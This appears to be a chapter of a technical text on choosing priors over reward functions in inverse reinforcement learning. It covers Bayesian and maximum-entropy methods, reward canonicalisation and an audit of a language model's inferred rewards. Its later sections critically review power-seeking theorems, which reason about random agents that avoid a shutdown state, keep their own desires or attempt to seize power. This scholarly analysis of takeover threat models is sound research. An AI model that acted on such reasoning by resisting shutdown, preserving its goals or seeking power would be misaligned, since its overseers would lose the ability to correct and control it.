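"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" suggests a uniform prior between −Rmax and Rmax for an analyst who is completely agnostic. An analyst who doesn't want to name a bound can try a density of 1 everywhere. Statisticians call this an improper prior because its total probability is infinite. Data often turn an improper prior into a proper posterior, but they cannot do so here if the agent is noisily rational and the task never ends. Adding the same constant to every state's reward would not change the agent's choices,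 so the posterior stays flat across all such constants, however much behaviour is observed. In the coin example, an observer with this prior would learn the sum of the weights, but the distribution for their difference would stay infinitely wide, so the observer could not predict what the agent would do if the coin were moved.

Many real problems have negligible rewards in most states, and for these Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Gaussian or Laplace prior centred on zero. The Laplace distribution fits their description better. If both have a variance of 1, it puts 13% of its probability within 0.1 of zero, against 8% for the Gaussian. It also allows more very large rewards, with 1.4% of its probability beyond 3 in either direction, against 0.3%. The Laplace density printed in the paper integrates to 2 instead of 1, and the correct version is

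exp(−|r|/2σ) / 4σ

For planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and most states have low ones, they suggest a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range. The normalised density for rewards between 0 and Rmax is

1 / (π√(r(Rmax − r)))

while the printed one integrates to πRmax. Neither slip affects inference, because constant factors cancel in Bayes' rule. The shape matters more. This density is symmetric, so it puts 20% of its probability in the top tenth of the range and 20% in the bottom tenth. Someone who expects goals to be rare would need a lopsided Beta distribution instead.

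A method may depend on a prior even when none is stated. Ramachandran and Amir prove that Ng and Russell's original algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior, provided that the expert's policy is optimal and fully known. They recommend using the posterior mean rather than the single most probable function, because the posterior typically has several peaks.

They tested the approach on random environments with between 10 and 1,000 states. They drew the true rewards independently from a Gaussian but used a uniform prior for the inference, so the prior was slightly wrong. Of the two simulated experts, one learned by trial and error and stopped short of the best policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. For both experts, the inferred rewards were much closer to the true ones than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the resulting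 policies lost less reward. In a 16-state environment, samples from the posterior also looked much like the set of generated rewards that had led to the same behaviour.

These results suggest that getting the shape of the distribution somewhat wrong does little harm. They don't test the independence assumption, which was true by construction. In a separate test on adventure games, where neighbouring states tend to have related rewards, a prior that linked neighbours did significantly better than the independent ones.

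### The coin and the edge under three priors

In the coin example, we know from the training levels that the trained agent's two weights sum to 1. The table compares what three priors imply about how that total is split between the weights. The Gaussian prior makes the weights independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The box prior is uniform, with each weight between −1 and 1. The single-goal prior gives an equal chance to an agent that values only the coin and one that values only the edge.

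| Prior | Mean of each weight | Variance of each weight | Chance that the agent dislikes the edge | Chance of a second run to the edge after one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.5 | 1/2 | 24% | 78% |
| Box | 0.5 | 1/12 | 0 | 64% |
| Single goal | 0.5 | 1/4 | 0 | 82% |

The Gaussian variance falls from 1 to 1/2 because knowing the sum removes half of the uncertainty about each weight. In the box, the edge weight is at most 1, so the coin weight must be at least 0. The coin weight is therefore uniform between 0 and 1, with variance 1/12. This variance depends on the size of the box. If each weight could lie between −3 and 3, the coin weight would range from −2 to 3 and its variance would be 25/12. Under the single-goal prior, each weight is either 0 or 1, so no possible agent has the mean weight of 0.5.

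Before anyone moves the coin, all three priors give the agent a 50% chance of running to the edge. The last column assumes that the agent is noisily rational with β = 2.2, as before, and shows how the priors' predictions differ once there is informative evidence. The single-goal prior allows only strong preferences, so one run to the edge is good evidence that the agent will run there again. The box includes many agents that hardly care whether they reach the coin or the edge, and one run is little evidence of what those agents will do next.

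No symmetric prior can break the original tie. Suppose a prior gives "coin 0.7, edge 0.3" the same probability as "coin 0.3, edge 0.7", and likewise for every other pair of weights. The likelihood of the training data depends only on the sum of the weights, so swapping them doesn't change it. The posterior is therefore also symmetric, so both weights have a mean of 0.5 and the agent is as likely to prefer the coin as the edge.

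Maximising entropy gives a symmetric prior whenever the constraints stay the same after swapping the coin and the edge. Swapping the two weights in the solution then gives a distribution that also satisfies the constraints and has the same entropy. Since there is only one maximum, the two distributions must be the same. To break the tie, an observer has to add a constraint specific to the coin. The developers have a reason to treat the coin differently, because they rewarded the agent for collecting it, but maximising entropy provides no way to express that reason as a number.

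The differences between the priors don't affect the choice of policy in a known environment, because Ramachandran and Amir prove that this choice depends only on the mean reward, and the three means are identical. The differences do affect the estimated chance that an agent actively avoids the edge, which ranges from zero to almost a quarter.

### Entropy over trajectories

"Maximum entropy" in the name of an IRL method usually refers to something other than a prior over rewards. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, maximise the entropy of a distribution over paths. They assume that a path's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. If a learner matches the expert's average feature counts, it earns the same reward as the expert whatever the true weights are. Many distributions over paths achieve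 this match, and Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the greatest entropy. When actions have certain outcomes, the derivation above gives

P(path) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z

where f(path) lists the feature counts. The multipliers θ play the part of reward weights. This formula gives the probability of behaviour once the weights are known, so it is a behavioural model and belongs in the likelihood.

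The path model differs from Ramachandran and Amir's model, in which the agent makes a noisy choice at each junction. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. A driver who chooses at each junction takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Ziebart and colleagues note that the return trip would have different probabilities, and they count this as a flaw in the junction model. The path model, however, is open to the earlier objection about near-copies of a route.

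They tested both models on people's objectives, using over 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The features were 22 counts of road types, speeds, lanes and turns. On 7,403 withheld trips, the path model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The junction model reached 77.3%, and a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route reached 72.4%. The gains are small but statistically significant. The path model therefore predicts taxi drivers better on this road network, but the test did not establish whether the inferred weights would still be right on a very different one.

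In the coin example, maximising entropy over paths does not separate the two goals. The method usually fits θ by gradient ascent, adjusting each weight in proportion to the gap between observed and predicted feature counts. In the training levels the agent reaches the coin exactly when it reaches the edge, so the two gaps are always equal and both weights change by the same amount. Fitting that starts from weights of 0 and 0 ends with equal weights, while fitting that starts from 1 and 0 keeps the difference of 1. The starting weights would therefore determine the conclusion about the moved coin, though few people would think of them as a prior.

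A prior over weights can still enter the method through sampling error. Ziebart and colleagues mention that if the feature averages are known only within bounds, the fit includes a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which is equivalent to a Laplace prior. In the coin example, the penalty would count against weights of 3 and −2, whose absolute values add up to 5. It would be the same for every split with two non-negative weights, since these always add up to 1.

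### The entropy of a utility function

Abbas applies the entropy formula to a person's utilities. Suppose someone ranks four holidays but doesn't say how much better each is than the next. If the worst has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, the three steps in utility between neighbouring holidays are non-negative and sum to 1, as probabilities do. Maximising their entropy makes them equal, so the utilities are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. For a continuous quantity such as money, the same procedure gives a straight-line utility function, which describes a person indifferent to risk.

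The output is a single utility function. Abbas also describes a proper prior for this problem, in which every set of steps consistent with the ranking is equally likely. The average step is again 1/3, but the prior includes the uncertainty around that average. There is a 25% chance that the second-worst holiday has a utility above 0.5, in which case the person would prefer it to an even gamble between the best and the worst.

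The two approaches disagree once a choice is observed. Suppose the person picks the second-worst holiday over that gamble and makes no mistakes. That holiday's utility must then be at least 0.5. Maximising the entropy of the steps under this constraint gives utilities of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, while updating the uniform prior gives averages of 0, 0.67, 0.83 and 1. The entropy method makes the steps as equal as the constraint allows, which puts the second-worst holiday at the minimum of 0.5, while Bayes' rule averages over all the utilities that satisfy the constraint. An assistant using the entropy method would therefore treat the person as indifferent between the holiday and the gamble, even though they chose the holiday.

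Abbas proposes maximum entropy utility for cases such as competitive bidding, where one party sees only another's past decisions. It gives a reasonable starting value when an analyst needs one number per outcome, and the prior over utilities shows how wrong that number might be.

### A prior fitted to other tasks

Records of earlier tasks can supply constraints for a new one. *Sequential Decision Making with Expert Demonstrations under Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Balazadeh, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2024) describes a tutoring program that has records of how a teacher taught earlier students. The teacher knew each student's learning style, but the records omit it. The program has to find out what works for a new student, and knowing which styles are common would help.

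The ExPerior method looks for a prior over tasks that would make the recorded behaviour likely, assuming the experts are noisily rational with a known β. Infinitely many priors can fit the records equally well. One version of ExPerior assumes a family of distributions, such as the Beta, and fits its parameters. The other assumes no family and chooses, among all the priors that fit well enough, the one closest to a reference distribution. The reference is usually uniform, in which case the chosen prior is the maximum-entropy one.

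A small example shows what this second version adds. Suppose each task offers two options with unknown success rates, experts always choose the better one, and they chose option 1 in 70% of the records. Option 1 must then be better in 70% of tasks, but it could be better slightly or by a wide margin. The maximum-entropy prior starts from a uniform distribution over the two success rates. It raises the density where option 1 is better until that region holds 0.7 of the probability, and lowers the density in the other region until it holds 0.3. The density stays uniform within each region.

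In general, the solution multiplies the reference probability of a task c by

exp(α₁m₁(c) + α₂m₂(c) + …)

where mᵢ(c) is the likelihood of the i-th record in task c and the α's are fitted numbers. If two tasks give every record the same likelihood, they get the same factor, and their relative probability stays exactly what it was in the reference distribution. ExPerior can therefore learn which tasks are common only where the demonstrations tell them apart.

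Balazadeh and colleagues tested it on bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options that give rewards with unknown probabilities. They sampled tasks from known Beta distributions, gave the learner 1,000 expert choices, and measured its regret. The table shows average regret for three groups of problems, grouped by how predictable the best option was.

| Prior used by the learner | Best option predictable | In between | Hard to predict |
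|---|---|---|---|
| True prior | 0.9 | 7.3 | 21.5 |
| True prior, approximate sampling | 11.0 | 21.2 | 39.9 |
| Maximum entropy, approximate sampling | 11.6 | 25.7 | 41.3 |
| Fitted Beta | 0.7 | 6.8 | 24.5 |
| Fitted Beta, approximate sampling | 60.2 | 40.4 | 45.6 |
| Fitted Gamma | 39.3 | 36.8 | 51.8 |
| Fitted normal | 546.5 | 492.5 | 461.8 |

The fitted Beta did about as well as the true prior, so knowing the right family helped a lot. The maximum-entropy prior nearly matched the true prior when both used the same approximate sampling method, and it beat the Gamma and normal families. Balazadeh and colleagues conclude that it is the better choice when the family might be wrong. However, the comparison with the Gamma and normal priors is somewhat weakened because a fitted Beta with approximate sampling also did worse than maximum entropy, even though its family was right. A wrong family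 may therefore not be the only reason those priors did badly.

The assumed reliability of the experts also affected regret. When the maximum-entropy version assumed almost random experts (β = 0.1), its regret was about 52 even when the experts were perfect. Assuming β = 10 reduced this to 38.5. A learner that treats good choices as noise has no constraints from which to build a prior. ExPerior also relies on the new task coming from the same population as the recorded ones.

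### A narrow posterior for a language model

Bou and colleagues use a Gaussian prior in their audit of a detoxified language model. This is the maximum-entropy prior when the only constraints are a fixed mean and variance, the same for every reward weight. The weights apply to features that are averages of the model's own internal states, so individual weights have no obvious meaning.

Bou and colleagues divide the data into five rounds and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They measure the remaining ambiguity by the logarithm of the determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix, which falls as the posterior's volume shrinks. For a version of Llama with about a billion parameters, it fell from −196 after one round to −897 after five. Accuracy at picking the detoxified output from a pair hardly changed, going from 76.0% to 75.2%. They interpret this to mean that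 sequential updating removes ambiguity that accuracy alone would not reveal.

There are reasons to doubt that reading. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in one batch or in five. If both procedures used the same data, the gap would have to come from the approximations or from the optimiser, which gets 3,000 steps in every round. If the single round used less data, some narrowing is expected. The gap is also smaller than it looks, because the log-determinant sums over all the features. With 2,000 features, roughly the number of internal dimensions in a model of this size, a drop of 701 means the typical variance fell by about 30%.

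The measure can also fall without limit while an important question stays open. In the coin example, more training levels would turn the posterior into a thinner and thinner ridge of the same length, so its volume would shrink towards zero.

The approximation that Bou and colleagues use makes this worse. They represent the posterior as a Gaussian with no correlations between weights, and fit it by a criterion that heavily penalises placing probability where the true posterior has almost none. Suppose the coin and edge weights have independent standard Gaussian priors, and the data measure their sum as 1 with an error variance of 0.01. In the true posterior, each weight has a variance of about 0.5, and the two are almost perfectly negatively correlated. An uncorrelated Gaussian can avoid the penalty only by being narrow in both directions, so the fitted variance is about 0.01 for each weight.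 An auditor would report that the agent values the coin and the edge equally, at 0.5 ± 0.1 each, when the correct margin is ± 0.7. More data of the same kind would narrow the reported margin but barely change the correct one.

It is unclear how far this happened in the actual audit, but the internal states of language models commonly contain many correlated dimensions. Reporting the variance along particular directions, such as the penalty on toxicity minus the penalty on some feature that accompanies it, would be more informative than reporting the total volume, but would require an approximation that keeps the correlations.

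Bou and colleagues have other evidence that the later posteriors are more useful. When they retrained the original model on the reward inferred after one round, it produced incoherent fragments that avoided toxic words. With the rewards from later rounds, the text was fluent and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward. The later rewards are therefore workable substitutes for the true reward on similar prompts, but a reward that agreed with them on those prompts and differed elsewhere would have passed the same test.

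They also inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts and checked whether the posterior would flag the results. The variance of the inferred reward separated marked from unmarked outputs well, with a score of 0.86 to 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, compared with about 0.57 for an ordinary toxicity classifier. Across outputs, this variance had a correlation of 0.989 with a standard measure of distance from the training data. Much of that correlation is built in. With uncorrelated weights, the variance of an output's reward is

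σ₁²f₁² + σ₂²f₂² + …

where the f's are its features, scaled to have mean zero in training, and the σ²'s are the posterior variances of their weights. Any output with unusual feature values gets a high variance, whatever the model is pursuing. This makes the variance a useful warning that a text is unfamiliar, but two objectives can disagree about a familiar-looking text as well.

Bou and colleagues suggest, as one possible improvement, a prior under which only a few features are likely to matter. Such a prior could separate objectives that are equally likely under the Gaussian prior, for instance by giving one large weight a higher probability than two medium ones. It would still give the coin and the edge equal probability, so it would favour a single goal without indicating which one.

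## How the description of the candidates changes the prior

The coin and the edge get equal probability only because each is one entry on a list. Suppose an observer lists "the right edge" and "the far end of the level" as separate objectives and gives each of the three entries a probability of one third. The edge then has a prior of two thirds, which doubles its odds against the coin. Both descriptions of the edge imply the same behaviour, so no evidence can undo the doubling. After one run to the edge, the posterior for the edge is 18/19, or about 0.95, instead of 0.9.

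Duplicates are rarely this easy to spot, and continuous rewards can't be listed and checked one by one. The problem affects inferences about both people and trained systems, but it has caused the most dispute over trained systems because several arguments that AI would seek power start from a randomly drawn objective.

### Stopping or continuing

Suppose a trained agent can either stop, which leads to outcome A, or continue, which lets it choose between outcomes B and C. An observer who has seen none of its behaviour wants to know how likely it is that continuing is optimal.

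If the observer gives the two first actions equal weight, continuing is optimal with probability 1/2. If the observer instead treats the rewards of the three outcomes as independent draws from the same continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and the six possible rankings of A, B and C are equally likely. A ranks first in two of them, so continuing is optimal with probability 2/3. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution. The draws don't even need to be independent, as long as swapping outcomes leaves the joint distribution unchanged and ties have probability zero.

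Counting policies brings the answer back to 1/2. A policy must list an action for each of the two decision points, so there are four policies, and two of them stop at the start. Those two differ only in a choice between B and C that the agent never makes.

An observer who settles on 1/2 believes that A has a 50% chance of being the best outcome, while B and C share the other 50%. That might be sensible if the developers tried to build an agent that stops, but neither 1/2 nor 2/3 follows from ignorance.

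We can split A into two versions, one with the lights left on and one with them off, and let the agent choose between them when it stops. If all four rewards are independent, continuing is optimal with probability 1/2. With k versions of A the probability is 2/(k + 2), or 1/6 for ten versions. If the agent doesn't care about the lights, both versions have the same reward and the probability is 2/3 again. The prior therefore has to include a judgement about which outcomes are alike, which cannot be derived from the number of outcomes.

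The timing of rewards also matters. Suppose each outcome gives a single reward on arrival, B and C arrive one step later than A, and γ = 0.5. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, continuing is optimal only a third of the time, because delay always reduces a reward's value. If they are drawn from a Gaussian centred on zero, the probability is about 0.60, because some rewards are negative and the agent benefits from delaying those.

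| Prior | Chance that continuing is optimal |
|---|---|
| Equal weight on first actions | 0.50 |
| Independent rewards on A, B and C | 0.67 |
| A split in two, all rewards independent | 0.50 |
| A split in two, Gaussian rewards, versions of A correlated at 0.8 | 0.59 |
| A split in ten, all rewards independent | 0.17 |
| Uniform rewards, B and C delayed | 0.33 |
| Gaussian rewards, B and C delayed | 0.60 |

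### Two versions of one reward

Shaping a reward leaves optimal behaviour unchanged, but it can change the density that a prior gives the reward. The earlier agent on a row of three cells has three possible moves: from the first cell to the middle, from the middle back to the first, and from the middle to the goal. The original rewards for these moves are 0, 0 and 1, and the shaped ones are 0.9, −1 and 0. Under independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, the density is proportional to

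exp(−½ × sum of squared rewards)

The sums of squares are 1 and 1.81, so the original reward has exp(0.405), or about 1.5, times the density of the shaped one.

Putting potentials on both the first and the middle cell gives many more versions. The version with the highest density under the Gaussian prior has rewards of −0.09, −0.10 and 0.02, which suggest an agent that dislikes walking and barely cares about the goal. Under a Laplace prior with the same scale for every move, the version with the highest density has rewards of 0, −0.19 and 0. An analyst who reported only the most probable reward would therefore describe the same behaviour differently depending on the prior, and neither description would resemble the original reward.

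The density also matters when the observer compares different behaviours. The prior probability of a behaviour is the total prior probability of all the rewards that lead to it, and this total depends on how the analyst wrote the rewards down.

### Choosing one representative

One remedy is to sort rewards into equivalence classes, choose a single representative of each class, and put the prior on the representatives. Researchers call this canonicalisation, and they developed it mainly to measure how far apart two reward functions are. The EPIC distance, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces each reward with

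C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S, A and S′ are random states and actions drawn from distributions the analyst picks, with the same distribution for S and S′. Any shaping terms in R cancel, so all shaped versions of a reward have the same C. EPIC then compares two canonical rewards by their correlation, which positive rescaling doesn't change. The STARC distances, which Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2023, are computed similarly, by canonicalising each reward, dividing it by a measure of its size, and taking the distance between the results.

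In the row of cells, each class of shaped rewards is determined by one number, E, which is how much better it is, starting from the middle cell, to go to the goal than to pace back and forth forever. Both rewards above have E = 1. An analyst could represent each class by a reward of E at the goal and nothing elsewhere, or by a penalty of 0.19E for each step back.

These representatives lead to different priors. If the goal reward has a standard Gaussian distribution, there is a 68% chance that E lies between −1 and 1, in which case the agent has no strong preference between the goal and pacing. If the penalty for stepping back has that distribution instead, the chance is 15%. With independent standard Gaussians on all three original rewards, it is 11%. Canonicalisation removes duplicates within a class, but the analyst still has to choose a distribution across classes, and the prior that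 a standard Gaussian produces depends on the representative.

Removing scale as well leaves two classes here besides indifference, one in which the goal is better and one in which pacing is better. Giving these two classes equal probability would amount to weighting the actions equally, which is only one of the options in the stop-or-continue example.

The analyst also has to decide which rewards count as equivalent. EPIC groups rewards only if they differ by just shaping and scaling, so its classes remain valid in a new environment. STARC's classes also depend on the transition probabilities, and group rewards that rank all policies the same way in one environment. In the original CoinRun levels, such classes would put the coin objective and the edge objective in the same class, so they would not help predict what happens when the coin moves.

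### Jeffreys and reference priors

Some priors are built so that the analyst's choice of parameter makes no difference. This is useful because that choice can otherwise change the probabilities. Suppose the trained agent's coin and edge weights are both positive. If the analyst makes the coin's share of the total weight uniform between 0 and 1, there is a 25% chance that the agent values the coin at least three times as much as the edge. If the analyst instead plots the two weights as a point on a graph and makes the angle of the line from the origin to that point uniform between 0° and 90°, the chance is about 20%.

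Harold Jeffreys proposed a solution in 1946. For a single parameter θ, the prior density is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information,

I(θ) = E[(d log p(D | θ) / dθ)²]

which measures how sensitive the probability of the data is to θ. If φ is another way of writing θ, the chain rule gives

√I(φ) = √I(θ) × |dθ/dφ|

The prior given by Jeffreys's rule changes as a probability density must when the variable changes from θ to φ, so two analysts who apply the rule to different parameters end up with the same prior.

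The rule works well for the part of the objective that behaviour identifies. Let S be the sum of the coin and edge weights, no longer fixed at 1, and let β = 2.2. A noisily rational agent finishes a training level with probability q = 1/(1 + exp(−βS)). The Fisher information for S is β²q(1 − q), and the resulting prior gives q the density

1 / (π√(q(1 − q)))

Under this prior there is a 20% chance that S is above 1, whatever scale the analyst uses for S.

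With two separate weights, the Fisher information becomes a matrix, and Jeffreys's rule makes the prior proportional to the square root of its determinant. The coin and edge weights affect the probability of finishing only through their sum, so all four entries of the matrix are β²q(1 − q) and the determinant is zero. The prior density is then zero for every pair of weights, and no rescaling can turn that into a probability distribution.

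The same thing happens whenever behaviour leaves a direction open. Suppose that moving the parameters along a direction v never changes the probability of any possible data. Then the derivative of log p(D | θ) along v is always zero, and so is

vᵀI(θ)v = E[(v · ∇ log p(D | θ))²]

A Fisher information matrix can satisfy this only if it is singular, meaning its determinant is zero. In the earlier case of 100 states and 4 actions, a noisily rational policy leaves at least 100 directions undetermined.

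Adding a moved-coin level to the planned experiment makes the Fisher information matrix non-singular. Jeffreys's rule then gives a proper prior, under which the agent has a 50% chance of running to the edge and, after one such run, a 75% chance of doing so again. But a test that nobody has run has changed the observer's prior, and the 50% comes from the symmetry between coin and edge.

Reference priors, which José Bernardo introduced in 1979, take another approach. They maximise the mutual information between the parameters and the data, in the limit of many observations. When the behaviour depends only on a part a of the objective and not on the rest, b, the mutual information is

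I(a, b; D) = I(a; D)

for any distribution of b given a. Maximising it can determine a prior for a, but every prior for b given a does equally well.

We can add a third candidate to the coin and edge objectives, an agent that would rather rest and so finishes a training level with probability 0.1. A uniform prior gives each candidate one third. The reference prior for an experiment with training levels gives resting 1/2 and the other two objectives 1/2 between them, so listing the edge objective twice would no longer change their combined share. However, splitting that share into 0.25 and 0.25 between coin and edge yields exactly as much expected information as 0.49 and 0.01, so the method does not determine the split. Later versions of the method set a prior for one parameter at a time, holding the others fixed. They fail here, as Jeffreys's rule does, because b has no Fisher information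 once a is fixed.

### Random objectives and power

Philosophers and AI researchers have used randomly chosen objectives to study instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals give an agent reasons to pursue the same means, such as survival or resources. If the idea is right, an observer could predict something about a trained system without knowing its objective. Mathematical versions of the idea need a distribution over objectives, so their conclusions can depend on how researchers describe the possible objectives.

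Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, consider agents that follow an optimal policy in a finite environment with a reward for each state. They define a state's power as the best discounted return available from it, excluding the current state's reward, rescaled and averaged over a distribution of rewards. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent stays forever in whichever of A, B or C it reaches, the power of its state is 1/2 once it has stopped and 2/3 once it has continued, because the larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3.

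Their main theorems do not require this particular distribution. Any reward function, such as 10 for A, 5 for B and 0 for C, has versions that reassign the same numbers to different states. In this example, four of the six versions make continuing optimal. This is what Turner and colleagues mean by "most" reward functions favouring an action. For agents that maximise average reward over the long run, the theorems imply that at least half of the versions of any reward function favour avoiding a single shutdown state when other permanent states are available. With discounting, the theorems need stricter symmetries between the options, which the delayed version of the stop-or-continue example lacks.

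A count of permutations gives a probability only if the permutations are equally likely. If developers succeed 90% of the time in making A the most rewarding outcome, continuing is optimal only 10% of the time, even though it is optimal under four of the six permutations. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

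The agents in this first result behave optimally, which trained systems rarely do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition on how a decision procedure responds to its parameters, which could be rewards or the settings of a training process. Suppose each parameter setting that leads to an outcome in a set X has n permutations that lead to an outcome in a set Y instead, and no two of the original settings share any of these permutations. Then at least n times as many settings lead to Y as to X. For example, suppose the possible endings in Pac-Man are death by ghost, a cherry and an apple, and the agent picks the one with the highest utility. Twice as many utility rankings lead to survival as to death. A procedure that always chooses death has no such tendency, because changing its parameters doesn't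 change its choice.

In Turner and Tadepalli's second game, Montezuma's Revenge, the result depends heavily on what the parameters describe. The player starts on a platform and can go up, down, left or right, or jump. If the parameters assign a reward to each first action and the agent picks the highest, four times as many permutations of the rewards favour one of the other actions as favour going down. If they instead assign rewards to where the agent ends up, and every first action except going down kills the player, most permutations favour going down. Turner and Tadepalli draw this distinction, and consider procedures that adjust to final outcomes both more useful and more worrying.

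The choice of description also affects how strong the tendency is. An agent that maximises a reward for the final screen leaves the first room under at least n times as many permutations as it stays, where n is the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down. This ratio is very large. If the reward instead depends on the values of four types of item, and the algorithm can explore a few rooms, the argument guarantees only that at least as many permutations lead it to leave as to stay. An algorithm that explores too poorly to find the way out stays in the first room under any reward.

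### Replacing shutdown with a dream

The main example in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) replaces a single shutdown state with a network of harmless states called Dreamland. An agent that enters Dreamland can move freely among these states but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem of Turner and colleagues implies that most reward functions favour entering.

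This has the same effect as splitting A into many versions. With ten dream states and independent rewards, continuing is optimal only one time in six. Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorem face a dilemma. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see the dream states as much the same, they rely on a judgement about how agents value states, which the count was supposed to make unnecessary. If they accept that agents would enter Dreamland, they have found an easy way to make agents harmless.

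The first reply seems better, but it changes the prior. Someone who expects the dream states to have similar rewards can still think that the outcomes available to a surviving agent differ more from each other than the dream states do. That difference would favour survival, but evidence for it would have to come from what trained agents care about.

Thorstad also objects that the theorems ignore what designers do, which the paper calls designer neutrality. An agent might be able to help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Three quarters of the permutations of a sound moral ranking put one of the harmful options first, but nobody would conclude that a reasonably decent agent has a 75% chance of harming her. Applying this count to a trained system would require an argument that training is about equally likely to produce each permutation.

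### Random desires over whole worlds

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow randomly draws a desirability for each complete way the world might turn out, including the agent's own choice. The draws are independent, and each comes from a distribution that is symmetric around a mean shared by all worlds. The agent is then equally likely to prefer either of two acts, whatever they might lead to. In a single decision with n options, each option has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being best.

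Without the symmetry assumption, the odds need not be even. If desirabilities are independent draws from an exponential distribution, most worlds are poor and a few are very good, and the agent prefers getting one world for certain to an even gamble between two others 4/9 (44%) of the time. With the mirror image of that distribution, where most worlds are good and a few are terrible, it prefers the certain option 56% of the time.

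Gallow proves that if desirabilities are Gaussian with equal variance and there are three or more options, acts that leave less to chance are more likely to be best. A gamble averages over several worlds, so its expected value varies less from one random agent to another and is less likely to be the highest. If two acts have certain results and a third leads to either of two worlds with equal probability, the gamble is best 30% of the time and each certain act 35%.

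This bias depends on how finely the analyst divides up the worlds. Suppose three acts each have a known result, and each act has a one-in-three chance of being best. If the analyst splits one act's result into four equally likely cases, one for each kind of weather, and treats the desirability of each case as independent, that act's chance of being best falls to 28%, even though the act itself hasn't changed. An agent that is indifferent to the weather would find all four cases equally desirable, which the independence assumption rules out.

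Gallow also finds biases towards keeping options open and towards keeping one's own desires. In one example, the agent can take today's prize and end the game or wait for another prize tomorrow. With ten equally uncertain prizes, only one plan takes today's, so the agent waits nine times out of ten. Similarly, in a simple case, an agent that keeps its desires can later choose between two worlds, while changing them leads to a third. If the three worlds have independent, identically distributed desirabilities, keeping its desires is best two thirds of the time.

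An agent that prefers to have more choices may still risk its life. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Far more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so an agent that picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it will probably play. Gallow concludes that there is some truth in instrumental convergence, but that it doesn't make catastrophe the default result of building a superintelligent agent.

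### Which comparisons hold under many priors

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) assumes less about the distribution. It must stay the same when the utilities of outcomes are swapped. It must also give positive probability to every positive-volume region of the space of possible utility functions, and zero probability to all outcomes having the same utility. Utilities may be correlated, and the distribution can have almost any shape.

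In Tarsney's simplest sense, one option gives an agent more power than another if it allows every probability distribution over outcomes that the other allows, and at least one more. The definition uses distributions because the agent may not be able to guarantee a result. A random agent is strictly more likely to choose the more powerful option, and chooses it with probability 1 if it expands what the agent can do in every direction.

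This result handles duplicates much better than a count does. In a version of the stop-or-continue example where an agent that continues can still choose A later at no cost, continuing is at least as good as stopping under every objective. If the agent flips a coin when indifferent, it continues with probability 5/6. Splitting A into ten versions, all available either way, lowers the probability to 7/12, but no number of versions could bring it below 1/2. If waiting has a tiny cost, the agent stops whenever it would otherwise have been indifferent, and with ten versions of A the probability of continuing drops to about 1/6. As Tarsney notes, most real choices close off some possibilities.

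Options that don't contain one another are harder to compare. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict the likelier choice under all the permitted distributions. A four-outcome version of the proof's example shows why. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and get each of the other three with probability 1/3. The other lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. An agent with utilities of 1, 1, 1 and 0 prefers to rule out the bad outcome, which gives an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent with utilities of 1, 0, 0 and 0 prefers to boost the good outcome, which gives 1/2 instead of 1/3.

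In general, the agent rules out the worst outcome if the gap between the two worst utilities is larger than the gap between the two best. If the four utilities are drawn independently from a uniform distribution, this happens 50% of the time. The probability is 25% for an exponential distribution and 75% for its mirror image. All three distributions treat the four outcomes identically, so ignorance about which outcome the agent prefers is not enough to determine how often it rules out the worst one.

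Tarsney expects the prior to matter less for agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every utility function ranks that position above most others. The prior can still matter if the agent might dislike the act of seizing power or the attempt might fail. Suppose an agent can either take outcome A for certain or attempt to seize power, with a half chance of getting its favourite of A, B and C and a half chance of getting something worth 0. The attempt is worthwhile for a third of random agents if the utilities of A, B and C are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, but for none if the utilities are all between 0.5 and 1.

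## Simplicity priors and their limits

A prior that treats the coin and the edge alike leaves them tied, but a simplicity prior can break the tie if one objective has a shorter description. A simplicity prior follows Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Analysts can use such a prior for a person's objective or a trained system's, but whether training produces goals with short descriptions is a separate, empirical question.

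### One half per bit

Suppose an analyst writes each objective R as a computer program in some fixed language. The description length ℓ(R) is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes R, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity. The simplicity prior is

P(R) ∝ 2^(−ℓ(R))

The base 2 comes from imagining a program written by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular program of ℓ bits then has probability 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the probability. These probabilities add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another. The maximum-entropy prior over complexities of 1, 2 and 3 also fell by a constant factor at each step, but that factor depended on an average that someone had to supply.

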